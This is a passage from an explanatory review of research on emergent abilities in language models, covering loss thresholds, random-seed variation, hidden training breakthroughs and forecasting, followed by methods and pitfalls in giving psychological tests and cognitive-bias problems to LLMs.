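L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove, and N₀ and α are fitted constants. Putting the two formulas together gives the size at which the ability should appear:

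N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

A smooth fall in loss can therefore produce a definite threshold in model size. The definition also explains why this threshold differs between model families, since a model trained on more text reaches the same loss with fewer parameters.

The figure of 2.2 applies only to this experiment. Loss depends on the text and on how the tokenizer splits it, so another developer's models might pass the same point at 1.9 or 2.5. Du and colleagues acknowledge that post-training also matters, because instruction tuning can raise scores on MMLU and GSM8K.

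### Equal loss, unequal ability

The definition works only if models with the same loss have the same abilities. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) found a case where they do not. They continued pre-training Llama 2, a model trained mostly on English, on Basque. One version received only Basque text, while a fifth of the other version's text was English.

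The two versions of the 13-billion-parameter model ended with almost the same perplexity on Basque, 2.79 without English and 2.82 with it (lower is better). On multiple-choice tests in Basque, however, the version without English scored 35.2 per cent and the version with English 42.5.

To find out why, Elhady and colleagues wrote a test of in-context learning that needs no particular language. The prompt might contain "85, 24, 63: 85" and "29, 47, 79: 79", from which the model should infer that it has to pick the largest number. The original 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 got 44.7 per cent of these puzzles right. After training on Basque mixed with English, it still got 43.4 per cent. When it was trained on Basque alone, its score dropped almost to zero within the first few steps and recovered only to 20.1 per cent. This damage also affected its score on the Basque exams. With English in the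 mixture, that score rose by 8 points between training steps 2,000 and 4,000. Without English there was no such rise, although the two perplexity curves looked very similar throughout. Including English in only the first tenth of training was enough to prevent the damage.

These models began with an ability and lost it when their training text changed, whereas Du and colleagues trained every model on one mixture from the start. The two results are compatible if loss indicates ability only among models with the same training recipe. The gap also varied considerably between models, and for the newer Llama 3.1 it was less than one point on the Basque exams. Still, a researcher could not have predicted from perplexity alone which version of Llama 2 would pass more exams.

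### The same recipe with different random seeds

Training runs with the same setup can give different results, because each starts from random parameters and processes its text in a random order. The random seed is the number that determines both. Scaling curves usually rest on a single run at each model size, because large runs are expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025, revised 2026), Zhao, Qin and colleagues instead trained small models hundreds of times.

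In one task, models were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested on 40-digit numbers. In another, they were trained to count from one number to another over sequences of up to 30 numbers and then tested on sequences of 60. The researchers trained models of many widths and depths, with 200 seeds per size for addition and 250 for counting. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups. Some models learned a procedure that worked on longer problems, while others with the same design and data failed almost completely.

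An invented example shows how this affects a scaling curve. Suppose that a researcher trains 100 models at each of three sizes, and that a successful model gets 90 per cent of the test right and a failed one 5 per cent.

| Size | Successful runs out of 100 | Most common score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20 | 5% | 22% |
| Medium | 45 | 5% | 43% |
| Large | 70 | 90% | 65% |

The chance of success rises by 25 points at each step, and the average score rises almost as evenly, but the most common score jumps from 5 to 90 per cent between the medium and the large model. If another researcher does only one run at each size, there is a 31 per cent chance that the ability will seem to appear in the large model and a 25 per cent chance that it will seem to appear in the medium one. In about a quarter of cases, a larger model will do worse than a smaller one, and the researcher may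 look for an explanation when the difference is due to chance.

The real results on addition looked much like this. The most common accuracy across runs jumped at a certain width or depth, while the average and the share of runs above 20 per cent rose more gradually. On the counting task, one seed gave scores that rose steadily with model size, while another gave scores that jumped. Over one range of widths, the average got worse as models grew because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs were still improving.

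Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a measure that changes continuously. The runs still fell into two clusters, so exact-match scoring did not create them.

Even with hundreds of runs, the change from no successful runs to some remained abrupt. Single-layer models never learned to count beyond the lengths they had practised, however wide they were. On the addition task, highly successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers. Zhao and colleagues take the size at which such runs first appear to be the minimum capacity the task requires. Most runs succeeded only at considerably larger sizes, so a researcher with one run per size would probably have put the threshold too high.

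### From toy tasks to language models

Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started with a trained model, the 500-million-parameter Qwen2.5, and replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random values. They then trained the whole network further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 random restarts for each mixture.

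When MMLU questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most models scored close to zero. At 10 per cent, they split into a group scoring near zero and a group scoring 25 per cent or above. When the share was above 20 per cent, all 80 models scored around the level of guessing or better. Increasing the model's size had a similar effect. With 10 per cent MMLU questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 reached at least roughly the level of guessing on every restart. The split in the smaller model also appeared in the loss on the correct answers, where a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001). Loss on the training text had only one cluster.

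A score near zero on a four-option exam is worse than guessing, and it meant that the model had failed to reply with a valid option. Many of the "successful" models had learned the answer format but knew little about the subjects. The restarted models also shared most of their original parameters, so they probably varied less than models trained from scratch would have. The experiment shows that chance can determine whether a language model learns an exam format, but it does not show the same for reasoning.

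Zhao and colleagues' grammar experiment tests an ability closer to those of real interest, though in very small models. To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question, an English speaker moves the main verb's auxiliary: "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A cruder rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first and produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The practice questions fitted both rules, but other sentences in the training text gave indirect evidence for one or the other. When 90 per cent of those sentences favoured the correct rule, three-layer models mostly scored around 70 per cent on sentences where the two rules give different results. Most six-layer models scored 100 per cent, but some scored zero because they had learned the crude rule.

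Chance may matter less in ordinary pre-training. Van der Wal and colleagues compared training runs with different random seeds and found that abilities generally emerged at similar stages, although a few runs differed substantially (cited in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

### Sudden changes under a smooth curve

A single training run can also contain sudden changes that don't show up in its overall loss. If a model learns a hundred things abruptly but at different times, their average loss falls smoothly. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) presents a way to look for such changes without choosing the skills in advance.

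Their method, POLCA, follows the loss on individual tokens. Training moves the parameters in many directions at once, and POLCA estimates how much each direction contributed to the change in a token's loss. It then groups tokens whose loss changed at the same time along the same direction, assuming that they depend on the same skill. The researchers tried it on a three-layer model learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the cases where the model had to carry a 1. In the best group, only about half the tokens involved a carry, compared with 97 per cent when they used POLCA. More than a third of POLCA's groups showed a sudden change after the ordinary loss had levelled off.

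In a three-layer model trained on English Wikipedia, the groups matched grammatical patterns, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. This is decent evidence that abrupt learning can occur while the loss falls smoothly, but the changes appear in a component of the loss that the researchers calculate, and a user might notice nothing. Nobody has yet shown this in a large model, where the calculations would take much more compute.

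Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found large, sudden changes in how many facts models learned. They mixed short biographies of hundreds of thousands of invented people into ordinary web text, trained models on the mixture and tested them on facts such as a person's city of birth. With the mixture held constant, small models recalled almost nothing, but above a certain size accuracy quickly rose past 60 per cent. The share of biographies in the text had a similar threshold. A model with 410 million parameters stayed near zero when biographies made up 30 per cent of the text or less, and reached 80 per cent accuracy when they made up 40 per cent. Longer training hardly helped below the threshold, and one small model trained on each biography about 3,000 times still recalled almost none. The jumps appeared in the loss on unseen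 text as well as in accuracy.

Gu and colleagues explain this as a problem of limited space. A model of capacity M can store biographies or patterns from web text, and training favours whichever lowers the overall loss most per unit of capacity. In simplified form, suppose that each unit spent on biographies lowers the loss on them by b, and that the loss on web text falls with capacity as A × M^(−α). If biographies make up a share r of the text, they become worth storing when

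r × b > (1 − r) × αA × M^(−α−1)

The right-hand side is the benefit of using the last unit of capacity for web text. This benefit shrinks as the model grows, until using that capacity for the biographies suddenly becomes more beneficial. For small r, the threshold share follows a power law, proportional to M^(−α−1). Gu and colleagues confirmed a power law of this kind on the invented biographies and on facts from Wikipedia, so these jumps are sudden and predictable.

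The transition is so sharp partly because every biography in the experiment appears equally often, which makes them all worth storing at about the same point. Facts in ordinary text range from very common to very rare, so a growing model would pass many separate thresholds, and its average knowledge could rise smoothly.

### Can a large sample of models hide a jump?

However, Sun and Wang (2025) examined 12 benchmarks across much larger samples, of 1,186 and 4,569 models, and found no sharp transition. With so many models, one lucky or unlucky training run has little effect on the curve, and there are few wide gaps between model sizes like the one between GPT-3's two largest versions.

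But samples of this size necessarily mix models with different designs and training. Suppose that accuracy jumps from 0 to 90 per cent at 3 billion parameters in one family of models, at 10 billion in a second and at 30 billion in a third. The average over the three families is 0 below 3 billion parameters, 30 per cent from 3 billion, 60 per cent from 10 billion and 90 per cent from 30 billion. With dozens of families jumping at different sizes, the average would rise gradually even though accuracy had jumped in every family.

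Public collections of results are mixed enough for this to happen. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes one of the largest, the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which held results for 4,576 models. The models had 64 architectures and ranged from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) argues, for similar reasons, that models of how ability grows with scale should allow for differences between families of language models.

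Sun and Wang's result is therefore good evidence that the typical score of available models rises smoothly with scale, but much weaker evidence about what happens within one family. Testing that requires fitting each family separately, and most families have only a few sizes, so the gaps that the large sample was meant to fill return. Du and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their models repeatedly during training.

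### Is it all in-context learning?

Krakauer and colleagues summarise a different kind of explanation, proposed by Lu and colleagues. On this view, larger models become predictably better at in-context learning, and instruction tuning makes them better at following directions. Apparently sudden gains in arithmetic or logic would then come from one general skill applied to many tests, rather than a separate new ability for each task.

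Elhady and colleagues' experiment supports part of this, since the versions of Llama 2 that lost more of their in-context learning also gained less on the Basque exams. But Du and colleagues' results suggest that in-context learning is not sufficient. Their English reading comprehension test, RACE, used multiple-choice questions with worked examples in the prompt, just as MMLU did. Models improved on RACE from the start, at losses where they were still guessing on MMLU. They could evidently make some use of the examples, so they more likely lacked knowledge of the subjects MMLU covers.

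In-context learning also seems to arrive suddenly. Barez and colleagues describe work by Olsson and colleagues on induction heads, parts of a network that continue a repeated pattern. Given the sequence A B C A B, an induction head makes C more probable because C followed the earlier A B. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, these heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, a short window in which in-context learning also improved sharply. One-layer models otherwise never acquired this kind of in-context learning, but they did when the researchers changed the network so that the necessary circuit could form within a single layer. If other abilities depend on in-context learning, some of their suddenness may come from it.

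Reasoning models make the claim harder to apply. They can solve difficult problems without worked examples, so learning from examples in the prompt cannot fully explain their abilities. Berti and colleagues attribute the models' skill at multi-step problems to reinforcement learning and to searching for an answer while they respond. That agrees with Lu and colleagues' broader point that post-training explains much of what people call emergent.

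### A simpler description of the inside

Krakauer and colleagues think the whole debate has looked for the wrong signs of emergence. They argue that in physics, a property is emergent when people can describe and predict a system with a few large-scale quantities and ignore its microscopic details. This definition does not require a sudden change. For example, an engineer can predict the flow of water from quantities such as pressure and total mass, without tracking every molecule.

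They list five conditions and expect at least some of them to hold in any case of emergence:

- Adding more components produces a new organisation with a simpler description.
- The system changes rapidly from one organisation to another, as in a phase transition.
- The system compresses information internally and uses the compressed form.
- It finds a new set of basic elements in which to encode regularities.
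- What it learns on one task helps it with different tasks.

Showing emergence in a language model takes more evidence than showing it in water. Water molecules are all alike, and their collective behaviour comes from simple interactions. A language model takes in an enormous amount of structured text, and training adjusts each of its parameters separately. Its impressive behaviour might therefore come from a vast store of special cases. Krakauer and colleagues compare this to a calculator, which contains many efficient routines but cannot adapt one of them to a new purpose. To show emergence in their sense, researchers have to find a simpler organisation inside the network, which a benchmark score cannot reveal.

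Some small models pass a test of this kind. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples early on, does badly on new ones for a long time and then suddenly gets them right. Barez and colleagues recount how Nanda and colleagues examined networks that had learned modular arithmetic, which works like adding hours on a clock. The networks used a method based on trigonometric identities. The circuit for this method grew gradually while test scores stayed flat. The scores rose once the circuit was complete and the network discarded its memorised answers. A short description, "it adds by rotating around a circle", now accounts for the behaviour of thousands of parameters. Neither side in the dispute over metrics would have learned from test scores alone that the mechanism behind this sudden change had grown gradually.

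There is much less evidence for large models. Berti and colleagues use a similar standard. For each ability, they ask whether a simple circuit tracks it, whether interfering with the circuit changes the behaviour, and whether the circuit alone is enough to predict the behaviour. Most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued have never been tested this way, and some may fail. Krakauer and colleagues quote researchers at Anthropic who found that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could faithfully describe their model's mechanisms.

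Krakauer and colleagues' standard for emergence is sensible for a scientific theory of these models, but it should not replace the simpler senses of the word. A model that solved problems by a million unrelated tricks would not meet that standard, but its developers would still want to know in advance when it would start solving those problems.

### How far ahead can anyone see a jump coming?

Forecasts usually start from loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes a two-step method by Chen and colleagues, which predicts a model's loss from its training computation and then its test score from the loss. The bend that Du and colleagues found can make this method fail. If every model so far still scores at chance, their scores can't be used to predict where the bend will come.

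Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that results on separate questions may be informative even when the total score is flat. As models grew, performance on hard questions first got worse and then better. On easy questions it improved, then declined, and then improved steadily. At first the two trends cancelled out, so the total score barely moved. It began to rise sharply when performance on the easy questions started its final, steady improvement. Wu and Lo used the separate trends to predict both where the sharp rise would begin and how models would perform beyond that point.

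Another way to forecast an ability is to train small models further on the task in question. Snell and colleagues, whose work Barez and colleagues describe, found that this extra training made the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would have, and that more of it made the ability appear in even weaker ones. They used this relationship to estimate when the ability would emerge without the extra training. Their forecasts used only small models and held for models trained with up to four times as much computation. That is useful for planning the next training run, though GPT-3's two largest versions differed in size by a factor of 13.

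Forecasts of scores for an average run still leave out the effect of chance. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) instead predicted when induction would appear in individual runs. Howe trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random seed, so a forecast based on size and data alone would have given the same timing for all of them. Induction heads need a part of the network that attends to the previous token, and Howe tracked when this part formed in each run. The order in which it formed across the 30 runs matched the order in which induction later appeared almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median warning came 975 steps before induction appeared, about 15 per cent of the training run.

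Howe then tried to make the method fail, using a language designed so that attending to the previous token was useful in itself, and blocking induction from developing. The simple warning sign gave a false alarm in all 10 blocked runs. A stricter rule, which combined it with other evidence about the mechanism, gave none. Howe had recorded every prediction before the relevant data existed. Barez and colleagues point out that in most research on early warnings, researchers instead identify a precursor after training has finished and then trace it back through saved copies of the model.

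The method requires choosing a specific ability and a precursor that researchers already understand, and so far it has worked only in small models. For most abilities that people would like to predict in large models, nobody yet knows which internal change to watch for.

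## How is a psychological test given to a language model?

Most of the results so far come from benchmarks that researchers built for computers. Researchers have to adapt a test built for people before giving it to a language model. They must decide how to word the prompt, how much randomness to allow in the model's output and how to interpret the answer, and each decision can change the score.

Psychologists use the Cognitive Reflection Test to see whether people check their first intuition. In one of its puzzles, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The correct answer is 5 cents. The intuitive answer is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

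### From test item to score

The researcher first chooses a test. In *Large language model psychometrics*, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) sort the options into established tests, items that researchers write for models, and items that a language model generates. For an established item such as the bat-and-ball question, people's results are already available, but the item was probably in the model's training data. A new item avoids this problem, but the researcher has to show that it measures the same thing as the established one.

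Researchers then turn the item into a prompt, usually by keeping the original wording and adding an instruction. They might ask for a number of cents, or offer four options: (A) 10 cents, (B) 5 cents, (C) 15 cents and (D) $1.00. Options make scoring easy but can give the answer away. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that models can often answer questions from popular benchmarks without seeing the question.

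The researcher then decides whether to start a fresh conversation for each item. Within one conversation, the model's earlier answers are part of the prompt for the next question. A model that has just worked through one trick question can use it as an example when answering the bat-and-ball question, so a fresh conversation gives a cleaner measure of the single item. A shared conversation is useful when the researcher wants to study how answers relate to each other. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, put 143 questions from the World Values Survey to models in one conversation to see whether their answers were related in the way people's are. In both cases, it is safer to query the model through its programming interface (API) than through a chat website. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in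 psychology*, points out that websites may carry over memories from earlier conversations and usually don't let the user choose an exact model version.

The temperature, T, sets how strongly the software favours the most probable tokens. If the model gives token i a probability p_i, the software picks it with probability

q_i = p_i^(1/T) / Σ p_j^(1/T)

Suppose the model gives "10" a probability of 0.6 and "5" a probability of 0.4. At a temperature of 1, it solves the puzzle 40 per cent of the time. At 0.5, this falls to 31 per cent. At 0, the software always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), so the model always answers 10 cents and seems unable to solve the puzzle.

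Replies can differ between runs even at temperature 0, because of rounding in the computation or because the company has changed the model without notice. Lin therefore recommends repeating the whole test in separate sessions. Testers could, for example, stop once the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average extends no more than 0.2 points either way on a five-point scale.

After collecting the replies, the researcher sorts them into correct, wrong and unusable. One reply might be "5 cents", another a paragraph of algebra that arrives at 5 cents, and a third might break off at the length limit. Suppose 60 replies out of 100 are correct, 20 are wrong and 20 are unusable. Accuracy is 60 per cent if the researcher counts unusable replies as wrong and 75 per cent if the researcher leaves them out. Either rule is defensible, but readers need to know which one a study used.

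For this puzzle, the researcher should also record which wrong answer the model gave, since 10 cents suggests the intuitive error and 7 cents some other mistake. A hundred replies from one model are repeated observations of a single system, so they are not equivalent to answers from a hundred people. Lin warns that ignoring this kind of dependence can lead researchers to understate the uncertainty by a factor of three or more.

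### Written answers and probabilities

A researcher can look at the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, as in the grammar experiment with the lion, instead of letting it write an answer. For the bat and ball problem, the researcher would compare the probabilities of "5" and "10" after the words "The ball costs".

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, argued early on that reading a model's word probabilities and asking it a question are different measurements. In one of their examples, a researcher can check whether the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", or can quote the fragment and ask the model which word is likely to come next. The question also tests whether the model can report on its own predictions, which it may fail to do even if it has learned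 the grammar.

One study tested six models, three versions of Flan-T5 and three from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families, both by reading their probabilities directly and by asking them questions. The models had to finish sentences, choose plausible endings (an archer releases an arrow, not an interview) and judge grammar. Reading the probabilities nearly always gave results as good as asking, or better. The two methods agreed less as the task became less like plain next-word prediction. A wrong answer to a question about grammar is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't learned the rule.

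Hu and Levy suggest that the probabilities a model assigns to text show its competence, and its answers to prompts show its performance. They discuss the opposing view of the linguist Katzir, who argues that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence because, unlike a person, it gains nothing from extra time. Reasoning models have weakened that argument, since they use extra time to correct mistakes.

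Probabilities can also mislead. Many researchers look only at the first token of the reply and take the most probable option letter as the model's choice. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two problems with this method. The reply may begin "I believe the answer is A", so that its first token is not an option letter. Or it may begin "A possible answer could be C", which the scoring program records as A. In the bat-and-ball problem, if option A is 10 cents, a reply beginning "A ball that costs 5 cents" would be scored as 10 cents. In output prefilling, the researcher writes the opening words of the reply so that the option letter should come next.

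Hagendorff and colleagues note that when a test has no fixed options, different ways of writing the same answer split its probability. If a model gives "10 cents" a probability of 0.35, "5 cents" 0.30 and "$0.05" 0.25, the most probable reply is wrong, although the two correct ones together have 0.55.

The two methods also give different results for confidence. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested five small open models on MMLU-Pro, an exam with ten options per question, and then asked them how sure they were. The models' stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than the probability they had assigned to their answers, and 60 to 78 points higher than their accuracy.

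The better method depends on the claim. Probabilities are better evidence of what a model has learned about language, while written answers show what users will see. For a reasoning model, the probability of "5" before it starts reasoning may be only weakly related to its final answer. Researchers often can't choose, because some models' probabilities are restricted or unavailable. For *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, probabilities were available for only the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-4o and for none from Gemini Flash 2.0 or Claude 3.5.

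### How much small changes matter

The order of the answer options can affect the score considerably. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites an early study by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka in which reordering them produced accuracy gaps of roughly 13 to 75 per cent across benchmarks. Later results seem to conflict. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) tested reasoning models on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science exam, and found that changing the order of the options or the position of the correct one usually moved scores by more than 5 percentage points. Models did best when the correct option came first. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the options on a law school admission test and found no significant change in any model's accuracy.

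Part of the conflict may come from the method. On a test with four options per question, a model that can answer half the questions and picks A for the rest scores 100 per cent if the correct option is always A and 50 per cent if it is always B. If the options are in random order, it scores about 62.5 per cent, and shuffling them again hardly changes that. To find a preference for a position, a researcher should therefore put the correct answer in each position in turn, as *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) does. The law test study also checked how often models chose each letter and found no significant preference.

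Stronger models seem less affected. On the law test, shuffling switched 0.5 to 6.2 per cent of the leading models' answers between right and wrong, compared with 25 to 30 per cent for small models. *Medmarks* (2026) likewise found larger effects in smaller models on medical questions, although order could still cause errors in the best ones. However, a very high score leaves little room for the effect to show. *Bits or permutations?* cites work by Tamba in which position bias was detectable only in models with roughly 60 to 95 per cent accuracy.

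The wording and layout of a prompt also affect results. Karmakar and Chatterjee moved the task instruction away from the text it referred to. This lowered accuracy in all five models by 6 to 47 percentage points on two tasks with short texts, sorting news items by topic and judging whether film reviews were positive. The largest drop, from 75 to 28 per cent, was in a Llama model sorting news. The same change had almost no effect on accuracy on reasoning questions. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest that models may treat a short text on its own as something to continue rather than classify, but they did not test this. Among ten models with 1 to 7.6 billion parameters, larger ones were not reliably less sensitive to such changes.

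A model may also decline to answer questions about its preferences. For example, a model asked whether it would rather meet new people at a party or talk to old friends may reply that it is an AI and doesn't go to parties. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *AIPsychoBench*, gave six models 21 questionnaires with 777 questions in total. With the plain questionnaires, only 70 per cent of replies were valid, and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 50 per cent. A short instruction to answer as someone taking a psychological test raised the overall share to 90 per cent.

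This instruction is a persona, and it changed the answers. Across the questionnaires' 112 subcategories, increases in score averaged 3.3 per cent of the maximum and decreases averaged 2.1 per cent. With a more elaborate persona that told models to avoid norms, the averages were 9.8 and 6.9 per cent. Xie and colleagues consider the smaller shifts acceptable, but they compared only questions that a model answered both with and without the persona. The comparison therefore cannot show how the persona affected answers to questions the model would otherwise have refused, which are the answers it was meant to obtain. GPT-4o, one of the six models tested, was also the auditor that decided which replies were valid.

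Xie and colleagues also gave the questionnaires in seven other languages. In 43 of the 112 subcategories, scores differed from the English ones by between 5 and 20.2 per cent of the maximum. The largest difference was in Arabic, in the subcategory for how far self-worth depends on God's love. In Russian, extraversion scores on one questionnaire were 8.2 per cent higher than in English. The models may have picked up cultural differences from their training text, but the translation may also have changed what the questions meant. A program translated them and two researchers checked only a sample, so the experiment can't separate the two causes.

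A chain-of-thought prompt asks the model to reason step by step before it answers. Hagendorff and colleagues recommend such prompts because tests without them can underestimate what a model can do. However, the bat-and-ball puzzle is supposed to show whether someone stops to think without being told to, so the prompt changes the test.

The effect of a chain-of-thought prompt also depends on the temperature. Libovický measured how far models' survey answers were from the average American's, as a mean squared difference on a scale from 0 to 1. With greedy decoding, a chain-of-thought prompt increased the distance for the Mistral model from 0.094 to 0.188. With answers sampled at a temperature of 0.7, the same prompt reduced it from 0.041 to 0.022. For comparison, the distance was 0.009 between the United States and Britain and 0.069 between Germany and Iran. The same model was therefore either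 about as close to American opinion as some Western countries are or further away than any country in the comparison, depending on the prompt and the temperature. Libovický recommends chain-of-thought prompts with dozens of sampled answers, although for another model, EuroLLM, the prompt increased the distance even with sampling.

Longer replies are also easier to score wrongly. Karmakar and Chatterjee's scoring program looked for the correct letter at the start of the reply or of its last line. With chain-of-thought prompts, average accuracy on a science exam seemed to fall from 80 to 14 per cent, well below the score expected from guessing. When they searched the same replies for phrases such as "the correct answer is", accuracy was 76 per cent. A correct reply to the bat-and-ball problem that began "Let x be the price of the ball" could have been marked wrong in the same way.

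### Has the model seen the test before?

Published psychological tests are especially prone to contamination. The bat-and-ball problem appears in papers, textbooks and web pages, often with the answer and an explanation of the common mistake. Many tests are short, and researchers keep the wording fixed so they can compare results over the years. Hagendorff and colleagues criticise many studies of language models for reusing such items unchanged. Questionnaires with no right answers are vulnerable too, since the training text may explain which answers count as extraverted.

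A researcher can detect recall by changing the item so that the remembered answer is wrong. In the bat-and-ball problem, if the bat and ball together cost S and the bat costs D more than the ball, the ball costs (S − D)/2, while the intuitive answer is S − D. With a total of $1.30 and a difference of $1.00, the correct answer is 15 cents and the intuitive one is 30 cents. A model that answers 5 cents, the correct answer to the original problem, has probably recalled it. A program can use the formula to generate as many new versions as the researcher needs.

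This test detects a memorised answer but not a memorised method. A model that has read a hundred explanations of the puzzle may solve every new version, as a student does after a lesson on it. Whether that counts as contamination depends on whether the researcher is testing the model's algebra or its resistance to an intuitive error on an unfamiliar problem.

A model that scores lower on new items may have memorised the old ones, but the new items may also be harder. If the prices were $34.17 and $28.49, for example, the model could make more mistakes in the subtraction. Lin says that systematic differences between equivalent versions suggest recall, but this inference requires the versions to be equally difficult. Ye and colleagues report that some researchers use a program to compare the meaning of rewritten items with that of the originals, but questions with similar meanings can still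 differ in difficulty.

It helps to change one thing at a time, first the objects, then the numbers, then the sentence structure. Researchers can also give the original and altered versions to people who have seen neither. If people also do worse on the altered version, added difficulty probably explains at least part of the model's drop. If they don't, it becomes more likely that the model was recalling the original, although a change that is easy for people may still be hard for a model. Disputes over altered analogy and belief-tracking tests are also about whether difficulty or recall explains the drop.

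### What good practice can fix

Hagendorff and colleagues recommend new wordings, varied prompts, shuffled options and more than one scoring method. They also suggest asking the model to put a marker such as "####" before its final answer, to make long replies easier to score. Lin arranges similar advice into six stages: define the claim, validate the test, design the experiment, run and document it, analyse the data, and limit the conclusions to what the evidence supports.

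In Lin's workflow, the evidence a study needs depends on its claim. If researchers only want a model to sort interview comments by topic, they can check its labels against those of human coders. If they claim that the model itself is conscientious, they also need to show that its answers are stable, that the test items belong together and that the score predicts the model's behaviour in other tasks. Lin would start with a plainer label, such as "response-organization tendency", and use the human term only after showing that the test measures the same thing in models and in people.

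| Step | Fault it can reduce | Fault it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Write or generate new items | Recall of published answers | New items may be harder or measure something else |
| Vary the wording and format | Results that depend on one prompt | Every version may share the same flaw |
| Put each option in each position | Preference for a position | The model may still guess from the options |
| Repeat the test in separate sessions | Chance variation and influence from earlier tests | A bias that appears in every session |
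| Compare scoring methods and check replies by hand | Misread answers | The methods may disagree with no clear reason to prefer one |
| Publish the plan before collecting data | Picking the most favourable result | The planned test may be a poor one |
| Record the model version and date | Confusion between versions | The company may change or withdraw the model |

The two sets of advice differ on temperature. Hagendorff and colleagues suggest temperature 0 or a fixed random seed when a study must be exactly reproducible. Lin replies that temperature 0 does not guarantee identical outputs and does not show whether the result would hold with a new wording or after a model update. A sensible compromise is to report results at both temperature 0 and the setting people normally use.

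A test that researchers have validated on one version of a model may need validating again on the next. Lin cites work by Chen and colleagues, who found that GPT-4's performance on several tasks changed substantially between its March and June 2023 versions. Lin proposes shared collections of validated tests, so that later teams can adapt them to new models instead of starting from scratch.

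## Do language models make the same reasoning errors as people?

A cognitive bias is an error of judgement that people tend to make in a predictable direction. Psychologists have written many problems to expose these biases, such as the bat-and-ball puzzle, and researchers have given many of those problems to language models. Four biases come up most often in these studies.

In framing, people choose differently depending on whether the same facts are described as gains or as losses. For example, they may prefer a treatment with a 90 per cent survival rate to an equally safe one described as having a 10 per cent mortality rate. In anchoring, people's estimates shift towards an irrelevant number. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tested models for anchoring by asking what percentage they would allocate to some purpose. One version first asked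 whether the percentage would be more than 74.

People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In the Linda problem, people read that Linda is outspoken, bright and politically active, and many then think she is more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. Belief bias is the tendency to call an argument valid because its conclusion is believable. For example, people often accept that if all diamonds are gems and some gems are transparent, then some diamonds must be transparent. This does not follow, because the transparent gems might all be of other kinds.

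### Twelve classic problems

*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022) tested the largest GPT-3 model on 12 well-known problems at temperature 0. The model solved six and made the usual human mistake on the other six.

GPT-3 gave wrong answers to the Linda problem and all three questions of the Cognitive Reflection Test. Its answer to another problem was that a large and a small hospital are equally likely to have days on which more than 60 per cent of newborns are boys, but the small one is more likely to, because small samples vary more. It also chose the wrong medical test for telling two illnesses apart. It solved three problems about cause and effect, one about which question to ask to find out why a boy was late for school, a logic puzzle with cards, and the cab problem. In the cab problem, people estimating the colour of a cab in an accident tend to ignore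 how many cabs of each colour the city has, but GPT-3's answer took those numbers into account.

Tang and Kejriwal mention the Linda and cab problems together and then write that GPT-3, unlike people, did not fall for the common fallacy, but this is true only of the cab problem.

By this count, all 12 answers were ones a person might give. But the problems are so well known that they may have been in the training data, and small changes to them produced answers that almost no one would give. The cab problem states that 15 per cent of the cabs are blue and 85 per cent green. When Binz and Schulz asked how likely it was that the cab was black, GPT-3 answered 20 per cent. When they changed the bat-and-ball problem to say that the bat cost $1.00 more than the bat, GPT-3 still answered that the ball cost 10 cents.

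Binz and Schulz also tested GPT-3 on a game that separates habit from planning. The player picks one of two spaceships, which reaches its intended planet 70 per cent of the time and otherwise lands on another, and then trades there for treasure or junk. A player acting from habit repeats any choice that led to treasure, whereas one who plans is less likely to pick the same ship if the treasure came from a flight to the wrong planet. In 200 simulated games GPT-3 behaved like the planner, although it had given the hasty answer to every reflection question. They concluded that there is no simple answer to whether GPT-3 deliberates.

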